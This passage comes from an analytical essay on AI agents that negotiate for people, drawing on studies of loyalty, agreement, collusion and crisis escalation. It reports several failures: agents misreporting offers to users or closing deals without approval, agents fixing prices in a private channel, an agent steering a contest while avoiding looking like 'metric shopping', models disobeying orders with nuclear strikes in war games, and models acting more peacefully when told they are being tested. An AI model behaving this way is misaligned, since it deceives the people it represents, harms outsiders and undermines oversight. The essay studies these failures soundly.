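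Misconduct toward the counterpart can occur with or without a user, so its rate can be compared fairly between the two. It rose from 2.6% of runs without a user to 5.5% of runs with one. Most cases were false statements about the state of the negotiation, such as an agent claiming that an offer had gone up by $1,000 when it had gone up by $200. That could easily be confusion rather than deceit. Negotiations with a user lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to make mistakes, but the extra length accounted for only about a third of the increase. Pan and colleagues don't know what caused the rest.

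Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so a person who judges their agent by the price would not notice the misconduct, and the agent gained nothing from it.

### What the agent owes the other side

Few people would call a buyer a fraud for saying he can't go above $60 when he would pay $100, but most would call a seller a fraud for saying a frame has never had a crack when she repaired one last month. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers make a similar distinction. They forbid false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the official commentary, statements about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

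Inventing a rival buyer crosses this line, although it serves the same purpose as a bluff. In 1952 the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a competing offer to get a higher rent. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied did much the same when they threatened to turn to buyers who didn't exist, though this happened in under 1% of runs even with a user present.

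An agent can also wrong its principal with a statement the counterpart has no right to complain about. Calling a target "non-negotiable" is an ordinary bluff, but the user in that negotiation had asked the agent not to do it, perhaps because he didn't want to lose the deal.

A loyalty test can reward an agent that lies to the counterpart. Liu's main score doesn't include honesty toward the other side, so an agent could earn full marks while repeatedly lying to the seller's agent. Microsoft's scores measure how much the agent got for its user and how carefully it acted. Training agents to do well on such scores could make them dishonest.

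One sign that this has already happened comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanied the model, which Li and Shi quote. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

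However, bargaining well doesn't always require lying. Liu's rule-based program won 70% of the gain available to a faithful agent by presenting evidence, appealing to a higher level when the counterpart stonewalled, and withholding its limit rather than stating a false one. An agent that doesn't lie may do worse against a counterpart that bluffs freely, but none of these tests measures how much worse.

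Anthropic is discussing such questions with law firms, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the story, reports that the company is looking at "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things, and at how an agent should judge whether another agent is reliable without becoming more and more suspicious. The company has not announced any rules.

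Lawyers are a useful but imperfect model for these agents. Two lawyers know that a stated limit may be a bluff, and either can lose a license for lying about the facts. But a person selling a bicycle to a stranger's agent may not know what the agent's developer allows. Colliander adds that Anthropic's researchers have compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggest that agents may also need certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These measures would mostly protect the principal and do less for the person on the other side.

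In friendly settings, an agent that considers others may serve its principal almost as well as a ruthless one. In Anthropic's book exchange, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the company's cheapest model with a stronger one made about six times as much difference. But the participants were colleagues swapping books, and the considerate agents sometimes accepted books their principals liked less, which someone who hadn't agreed to such generosity could reasonably call disloyal.

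A representative also has a duty to other people to refuse when the principal wants something seriously wrong. Suppose the bicycle is stolen, and the thief's AI assistant passes the sale to a second agent with instructions to sell quickly for cash. The second agent sees only those instructions, so it has less reason to refuse.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of this kind on 49 harmful tasks, such as cyberattacks and theft of private data. None of the tasks were negotiations. Each of six models received the tasks directly, and then in a setup where one copy could pass the work to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone, while in the chain the second copy fully executed its instructions in 77.6% of them. For GPT-5, the figures were 22.5% and 36.7%. The rate also rose for the Gemini and Qwen models, but it fell from 20.4% to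 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell slightly for Kimi-K2.5.

Delegation may explain only part of this result, because Ying and colleagues also put the delegating copy under pressure to finish the job. They also count "full execution" whenever the second copy carries out the instruction it received, which the first copy had often rewritten to remove the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on a task with its harmful purpose intact only 2% of the time, so some of the work behind its 36.7% full-execution rate may have been harmless. DeepSeek is a clearer case because it passed on the harmful purpose in 65% of tasks.

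### Approving a deal that the agent describes

Requiring the agent to get the principal's approval before closing a deal is a limited remedy for many of these problems, because the principal usually relies on the agent's own account of the deal. In Pan and colleagues' study, every user had to consent to the deal, and agents still misreported the negotiation in 13% of runs. One agent told its user to accept because the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

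Some agents in Liu's test asked their principals to approve an amount that the counterpart hadn't offered. The rate was at most 7% for every model but one, and some of these requests may have been for permission to make a counteroffer. Agents also accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the approval they needed in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model.

Liu added a check in code that blocked binding actions without approval. It stopped nearly all unauthorised deals by Qwen3.5-9B, the model Liu tested it on. The share of fully faithful results didn't rise significantly, because the agent could still reveal secrets in its messages.

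Requiring the principal's approval works best against deals that the principal can recognise as bad from their terms alone. A buyer with a $100 limit won't approve a price of $120, but he may well approve $95 if the agent presents it as the best available price, even if a lower one is available. Or suppose the seller has offered delivery in two weeks for $70 or by Saturday for $90, and the agent mentions only the cheaper offer. The buyer approves it, although the Saturday offer would have left him better off.

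A better approval screen would take the facts from the record instead of from the agent. Ordinary code could copy the price, delivery date and conditions from the current offer and list the seller's other offers beside it. The buyer would then see the Saturday option whether or not the agent mentioned it. If the agent claimed that the seller wouldn't go lower, he could check her last message. This would take him half a minute when buying a bicycle, but a company with thousands of contracts could check only a sample.

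A separate model could also read the whole exchange and warn the principal about errors in the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar check for researchers, comparing what agents told their users with what had happened in the negotiation, but only afterwards. No one has tested whether such warnings would help real people decide. A checker built on the same model as the agent might miss the same errors.

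Having to ask permission can even strengthen the principal's position. An agent that needs permission to go above $60 can truthfully tell the seller that it isn't free to accept $85, so it gets some of the bargaining advantage of a commitment without lying. But asking causes delay, and the seller may find another buyer while the agent waits for the principal to reply.

Approval at the end comes too late to protect a secret the agent has already shared. Liu's scenarios partly address this by requiring the agent to ask before sharing certain documents. To protect other private information, software would have to check each message before the agent sends it. The software could catch a passport number fairly easily but would have more trouble with a casual mention of a weekend trip.

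## Do agents find the agreements open to them?

An agent may respect a buyer's limits and keep his secrets but still fail to buy him a bicycle, even though he would have paid $100 and the seller would have taken $40.

The two agents may deadlock, one holding out for $85 and the other for $55, until the seller gives up. They may agree on delivery on Sunday, after the buyer's cycling trip. They may follow different conventions. If the buyer's agent writes "$70 works for us" and treats the sale as closed, while the seller's agent reads the message as one more offer, the seller may sell the bicycle to someone else that evening. Or the agents may not know what their principals want. If nobody told the buyer's agent about the trip, it may never ask for delivery by Saturday, and this kind of failure is the hardest to notice because the agents still reach a deal.

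Agents can also agree too easily, on terms that are worse for a principal or an outsider than they should be. For example, customers overpay if the agents of competing shops agree on a common price.

### Nearly every deal, but slowly

In Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two levels are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and if they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all.

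The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and realized 95.4% of the attainable surplus, before counting any cost of delay. Failed negotiations accounted for about one percentage point of the missing surplus. Almost three points came from otherwise sensible deals that set the wrong quantity. For example, if demand is 40 and the buyer orders 60 units, 20 go unsold and the pair earns $600 instead of $1,200. The payment doesn't affect the surplus in this game because it only moves money from one side to the other.

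However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. In theory, a buyer who makes the first offer can get a deal at once. A seller who goes first should make an offer that suits a buyer with high demand, and a buyer with low demand will make an acceptable counteroffer in the second round. Agents acting as sellers instead opened with about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither type of buyer.

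If each round of delay destroys 10% of the surplus, the 1.73 unnecessary rounds the agents used would destroy about 17% of it (1 − 0.9^1.73), shrinking the $60 surplus on the bicycle to $50. When Liang and Xu told both agents that they would lose 10% a round, the agents took even longer, 3.39 rounds, and by the same calculation lost 20%. Across all the discount rates Liang and Xu tried, some of them much steeper, the loss ranged from about a fifth to a third.

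These losses don't carry over directly to real purchases. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, too little time for a bicycle to lose a tenth of its value. Liang and Xu call the discounting a stress test. Delay causes larger losses when each round has to wait for a person, such as when the agent needs its principal's approval for every new offer.

| Models | Agreements | Average rounds | Surplus before counting delay | Surplus after counting delay |
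|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The leading models found better deals but took the longest to find them, and counting the delay erased their whole advantage. Qwen3-Max, the slowest, realized 98.7% of the surplus before counting delay and 50.8% after. GPT-5.2 was faster when Liang and Xu let it reason more before each message. The agents also took some account of time, since they needed more rounds when the researchers removed the penalty for delay from their instructions.

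The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also avoided deadlock when they bargained with one another, agreeing in all 1,440 negotiations despite their different approaches. Google's Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming more than 80% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits. This difference affected how much each agent got. These agents could back down, whereas two firm agents in the firm-or-flexible game can't, and so lose the sale.

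The set-up made agreement easy, though. Both sides knew the production cost, the resale price and each other's patience, and neither had anyone else to trade with. A profitable deal always existed, so an agent that never walked away would have looked good. Agents did worse in the messier AgenticPay simulations, where they bargained over several terms at once. Pairs using the best model realized only 58% of the available surplus. The two tests differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the extra terms.

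### Offers that are easy to accept

A high rate of agreement can be a bad sign. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a purpose-built program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values chips of the other colors at between 10 cents and $1 each. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can therefore gain by selling them to a player who values them at 90 cents. Each player proposes three trades, which the others can accept or refuse.

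The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that start with the known odds for each chip's value and update them as other players accept or refuse offers. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated the largest total gain possible if everyone's values were public and nobody ended up worse off.

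The Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of that maximum, depending on the number of colors. People and GPT-4o each captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. No group could be expected to reach 100%, because the players' values were private.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, which they seem to have considered fair. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and the other models readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused. The Bayesian agents still gained the most surplus, so ranking the agents by accepted offers would have nearly reversed their order.

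An early trade can also rule out a better one. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents swapped nine red for nine blue, a gain of $1.80. On the next turn another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the first player $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o often lost better trades this way.

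The models in this comparison date from 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The Bayesian agents also had a large advantage because the researchers had programmed them with the structure of the game, which nobody can do for an ordinary purchase. Each group contained only one kind of player. When a generous model trades with its own copies, its concessions go to other members of the group, so they don't lower the group's total. If the other side were a Bayesian agent or a shrewd person, the model's principal would lose whatever the model conceded.

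### Different conventions and identical habits

Hammond and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which two models usually failed to make way for an ambulance because they had learned different national rules. Each rule works well when all drivers follow it.

Negotiators usually have time to clear up misunderstandings, and being able to use language helps a little. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to exchanging numbers, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the realized surplus from 95.4% to 92.8%. Some confusion remains even when agents can write freely. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit instead of the total payment. The researchers corrected the figures by hand, but two companies that had signed for 60 units at "$45" would have had a dispute about whether the buyer owed $45 or $2,700.

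Using the same model on all sides would remove many such clashes, but it causes problems when agents need to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a shared project at the same moment gave their separate copies the same name. In another, the agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they began asking for a slot up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Most must have been repeats, so the count overstates how many jobs went undone, but the agents had clearly made the system worse for one another.

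The same thing happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does it. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they'll have different instructions and won't all be Claude.

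### What the agent was never told

Anthropic found that the agents in Project Swap, its book exchange across six offices, traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

The agents' rankings missed much of what the employees preferred, matching the employees' own rankings on only 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each one Anthropic could check whether the agent ranked the employee's preferred book higher. Guessing would get 22 or 23 pairs right on average, and these agents got about 27.

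About four trades in ten were mistakes, but most of these may have been minor because they involved books that the employee liked almost equally. If a person's liking for the books and the agent's estimate of it both follow a bell curve, agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Someone who lets the agent pick one of the ten books would then get, on average, roughly a third of the improvement over a random book that he would have got by choosing for himself.

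Better bargaining can't recover the other two thirds. An agent that ranks its person's preferences wrongly may bargain well for a novel the person will never read. Similarly, one agent in the earlier Anthropic marketplace bought a man the same snowboard he already owned.

When Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, switching to a stronger model helped more than telling the agents to be ruthless. This is compatible with the finding about information, because a stronger model can do more with the same five-minute chat, but neither change gives the agent information the employee left out. The result may also depend on the goods. Someone selling a bicycle can state a minimum price in a sentence, but few people could explain their taste in novels even in an hour.

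Agents sometimes fail to pool the facts they need, even when the group has all of them. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts made the alternative better. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

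The weaker models were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, because they converged on what everyone already knew. Discussion didn't correct this. Pooling facts should be even harder in a negotiation, because a buyer's agent has a reason to keep quiet about Saturday, while these agents had no reason to hide anything.

Training agents to believe each other more readily would be a risky remedy. An agent needs to take a lone dissenter seriously but also notice when one is lying, and making it more trusting in general would make it better at the first but worse at the second. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

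### Agreements at someone else's expense

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product in a simulated market. Each bought it at the same wholesale price and was told to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

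Anthropic counts both as collusion. The evidence for the silent version is weaker, because fierce competitors would also end up charging the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price was above cost, and Anthropic gives no figures for this. Hammond and colleagues cite better evidence that programs can keep real prices up without an explicit agreement. Margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing software.

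A test of loyalty would not catch the agents that fixed prices in their private channel, because each did what its principal had asked and made him more money. The customers who paid the higher prices had no agent in the conversation. The written agreement would probably be illegal but the silent matching would probably not, since American and European competition rules forbid rivals to agree on prices but generally let a shop copy a competitor's displayed price. A deal between a single buyer and a single seller can also harm outsiders. If two companies' agents save money by agreeing on deliveries at three in the morning, the neighbors lose sleep.

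In other cases, a principal loses out. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. In several runs, agents using Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest to see which version ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up what their users had asked for.

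A contest is a reasonable way to settle such a dispute, and at least two users were going to be disappointed because the program could be in only one language. But the users should have chosen the language themselves, or at least agreed to the contest. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents had reached a peaceful agreement would have given the agents a perfect score.

### What better models can fix

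Better models clearly make fewer calculation mistakes. In the supply negotiations, the weakest group of models missed 9% of the attainable surplus and the leading group missed about 1%, before counting delay. Better models may also be better at pooling what they know, but the evidence for this comes largely from one model, Mythos 5. It did far better than the rest but still did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

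Agents can raise their success rate without learning to cooperate. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, the older models' contributions often conflicted and never made it into the finished program. Most newer models got far more of their work in, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with a good deal of shared work. Negotiating agents might similarly reach plenty of deals by discussing only price and never the delivery date, but they would miss the best deals.

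Principals can limit delay themselves. Liang and Xu recommend a cap on the number of rounds, a rule for calling in a person when talks stall, and a final-offer procedure for urgent contracts. But a tight cap can lead to worse agreements, since the leading models seem to have used their extra rounds to find better quantities.

Collusion is unlikely to become less common as agents improve, because an agent that understands its rivals well can see more clearly that a price war would hurt them all. Preventing collusion requires rules about what agents may tell each other and someone to monitor prices.

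No model can act on a wish that its principal never expressed and that nothing else reveals. A better model could ask more useful questions or, with permission, look through the principal's messages and past purchases. Anthropic could repeat Project Swap with a half-hour interview, or with access to each person's reading history, to see how far the 61% rises. But the information that helps an agent find a good deal can also hurt its principal if it leaks. A buyer's agent that knows about the cycling trip can propose Saturday delivery, and might also accidentally reveal that the buyer is in a hurry.

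## Do agents make conflicts worse?

If the bicycle sale falls through, the buyer keeps his money and the seller keeps her bicycle, but a conflict can leave both with less than they started with.

### From refusal to harm

Suppose the buyer finds a crack in the frame a week after paying $70 and asks for $50 back. The seller refuses. The buyer threatens to post a bad review unless she pays, and she threatens in return to report him to the marketplace for extortion. Both carry out their threats. The review costs her $200 in lost sales, and he loses an account worth $150 to him, so together they lose $350 over a $50 dispute.

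Escalation is a sequence of moves in which each side raises the harm it threatens or does. Not every threat leads to escalation. For example, a threat to go to small-claims court can get a fair offer from someone who has been ignoring a fair request. But if the other side answers with a bigger threat, backing down becomes harder, because it now means looking weak as well as losing the money.

Agents could make conflicts escalate faster. Like other advisers, they usually get only one side of the story. In a dispute over a cracked bike, the buyer may tell his agent about the crack but not the kerb he rode into, so it recommends firmness. The seller's agent, which has been told only about a careless rider, recommends the same. People will think before paying a lawyer $300 for a threatening letter, but an agent can write one for a few cents. Two agents can also get from refusal to harm in under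 a minute, before either principal has read the messages. If they have bound themselves to carry out their threats, neither can stop.

On the other hand, software doesn't get angry, and a principal can tell it to wait until morning. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and researchers have studied the question mostly with simple games and simulated wars.

### Six games with high stakes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, such as arms races and election manipulation. GPT-5.1 wrote each story to fit one of six classic games in which two players each choose between two actions. Each model read a story once from each side and recommended an action each time, so it in effect played against a copy of itself, without being able to exchange messages. The two recommendations produced the best total result for the players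 in 61% of cases. An earlier version, from February 2026, had 2,009 stories and gave 62%.

In one story, a defense minister and his rival each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The story describes the outcomes in words, so the numbers here are illustrative and match the story only in how they rank those outcomes.

| | Rival accepts limits | Rival accelerates |
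|---|---|---|
| Minister accepts limits | 5 each | Minister −8, rival 8 |
| Minister accelerates | Minister 8, rival −8 | −3 each |

The minister and his rival face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival accepts limits, the minister gets 8 by accelerating and 5 by accepting them too. If the rival accelerates, the minister gets −3 by accelerating and −8 by accepting limits. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with −3 each when they could have had 5. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

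| Game | What the players face | Stories | Best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by betraying the other | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and it is a disaster if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | The best result requires both to take a risk | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both need to make the same choice | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both need to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
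| No conflict | One choice is best for everyone | 28 | 100% |

The models did fairly well at the firm-or-flexible bicycle game, which is a game of Chicken, probably because the stories made the disaster vivid. They did worst in the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, they made the same choice slightly less often than two players tossing coins, who would match half the time. Often, both copies insisted on the option their own side preferred.

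Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint result in 98% of stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. More capable models weren't consistently better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model can score well and still represent its user poorly, because Cobben and colleagues add up both sides' results. The minister's adviser works for the minister, who gets his worst outcome if he accepts limits and his rival doesn't. Playing against a copy hides this problem because the copy usually makes the same choice. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 percentage points. It kept recommending cooperation, but many of its counterparts did not.

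### Why the same models betray each other elsewhere

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde reports that recent models consistently defect (choose the selfish action) in dilemmas they play only once. The experiments come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which six models played four such games against one another and against copies of themselves. They averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

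This conflicts with the 61% less than it appears to. That figure includes games in which nobody gains by betraying anyone, and in the prisoner's dilemma alone it is 47%. The instructions also differed. Tewolde and colleagues described the games by their payoffs and told each model to maximize its own points, whereas GT-HarmBench used stories about weapons and hospital patients.

Cobben and colleagues tested how much the stories mattered by removing them and showing the models only the payoffs. The models then chose mutual betrayal in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average. Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating almost every time to never reaching mutual cooperation. Adding the payoffs to the stories also lowered the rate of best joint results in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average, though some models hardly changed.

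A negotiating agent's instructions probably resemble those in CoopEval more than those in stories about disasters, because the principal asks for the best possible deal and the stakes are a sum of money. If so, models' cooperation in the disaster stories is weak evidence of how they would handle a dispute over a refund.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules of the games so that cooperating could be the selfish choice. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

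The simplest change is to let the same two players meet again. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until someone defects can expect 10 points each. A player who defects at once gets 3 points and then about 1 in each of the four remaining rounds, for a total of 7.

Players can also sign a contract. If they agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the victim 2 points, then a player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 for cooperating, whatever the other player does.

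The mediator in this experiment, unlike a human one, makes the choice for any player who hands it over. It might announce that it will cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. If both use it, they get 2 points each, while a player who stays out gets at most 1 against someone who uses it.

With reputation, players meet a new partner each round and can see how that partner behaved before.

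| Rule | Average score | Score after better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which people switch to whichever models earn the most. Without added rules, this switching drives out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, but it favors cooperative models when interactions are repeated or when mediators or contracts are available. Market pressure could therefore make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the rules.

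The poor result for reputation is a concern for online marketplaces, which rely on ratings. Tewolde suggests that agents find a contract easier to use than a history they have to interpret, and giving them more history made the results worse. However, the experiment covered only one or two versions of each rule. A simple star rating might work better than a list of past moves.

GT-HarmBench also tested rules, but they ranked differently. Telling six models that a respected mediator recommended the cooperative action raised their success rate from 62% to about 93%, while contracts added only 3 points. The wording of the prompts explains much of this difference. The mediator prompt named the right answer, so it mostly tested whether models follow a recommendation. The contract bound only the other side. In Chicken, each copy of the model was told that its counterpart had legally committed to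 give way, which made pressing ahead look safe, and the share of games ending in disaster rose from 6% to 38%. A contract that bound both sides would have prevented those disasters.

Non-binding messages had a similar effect, raising disasters in Chicken to 26%, and the danger here is more realistic. If each side promises to back down and tries to exploit the other's promise, neither backs down.

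Contracts also need a court or a marketplace to enforce them, and two governments in a military crisis generally have neither.

### Simulated wars

The best-known early test of language models in crises between nations is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for rival nations. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The 2026 paper also describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

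These models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. They chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

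Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 plays in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

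The last column represents only three cases, and a model deliberately chose all-out war in just one of them. The game included random accidents that replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent was not told. GPT-5.2 twice chose a very aggressive action that an accident turned into all-out war. Accidents happened in 86% of games, so models often had to respond to attacks that nobody intended.

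Threats mostly led to retaliation. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving ground, even a minimal concession. Some reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position.

Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude won every game against other models when there was no deadline but lost most of the games with one, partly because it mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But deadlines are common in ordinary bargaining, and an agent could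 easily pass a safety test without deadlines yet become dangerous when one approaches.

Payne's games don't show whether people would have done better, because no people played them. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have had far more to lose than players in a game. The scenarios also gave the models reasons to stand firm, and human players might well have refused to concede too. In some scenarios, backing down would encourage allies to defect, and in others a rising power had an opportunity that might not come again.

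A few studies compare models with people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models playing out a crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real crises. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds and then diverged. They nearly always justified their actions by appealing to stability and cooperation, so an agent's explanations would sound reassuring even when its actions were worrying.

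The results may also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Earlier research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. So his percentages are better evidence that models can escalate badly than of how often they would.

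### Are the models only playing a part?

Sceptics can object that a model in a simulated nuclear crisis is continuing a familiar kind of story. Thrillers and war games are full of leaders who refuse to back down, and few thrillers have both sides make small concessions early on. The model may also have detected that nothing is at stake.

The set-up of Payne's games may account for much of the models' aggression. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average rating was 20.7, so most models were reluctant when asked directly. The models in Payne's games, by contrast, were already in a crisis, with an opponent to beat and territory to win. The two studies had no models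 in common, so the comparison is loose.

Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness fell in every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian casualties now had the largest effect on the answers of 12 of the 20 models, whereas the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 without the added sentence.

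These results make it harder to dismiss the crisis simulations. If the models in Payne's games had suspected a safety test, they would probably have behaved more peacefully, so the games would understate the danger. But a model that recognizes a war game may try to win it, and Chupilkin's sentence doesn't test for that. In GT-HarmBench, a second model checked 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs that the tested models had noticed the test and changed their behavior to pass it. It found such signs in only 9 samples, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

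Playing a part would also be dangerous in a real crisis, because a model advising a government would still receive its information as text, and a report of troops at a border reads much like the opening of a thriller. If the genre determines the advice, the government has good reason not to ask for it. The objection is more convincing against using these results to predict ordinary disputes. A complaint about a bicycle frame belongs to a different genre, in which people mostly apologise and offer refunds. In the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, the counterparts of a ruthless agent often just walked away.

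Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model the same crisis twice, once as a game with a named opponent and a winner, and once as a folder of routine briefings with a request for a recommendation. If the model escalated only in the game, the sceptics would be largely right.

### Threats against something worthless

Another approach is to accept that some threats will happen and try to make them harmless when they are carried out. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy a shop's $100 shipment unless the shop's agent pays $40. Carrying out the threat would cost him $5. The agent pays 70% of the time, and when it refuses, he destroys the shipment. The shop loses an average of $58, with $28 in payments and $30 in destroyed goods.

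Suppose the owner gives the agent a *surrogate goal*. She creates a digital token that is worth nothing to her and has the agent treat its destruction exactly as it would the loss of the shipment. The blackmailer can threaten the token instead, and the agent will still pay 70% of the time. If it refuses, he deletes the token, which costs him $1.

| | Threat to the shipment | Threat to the token |
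|---|---|---|
| Shop's average loss | 0.7 × $40 + 0.3 × $100 = $58 | 0.7 × $40 = $28 |
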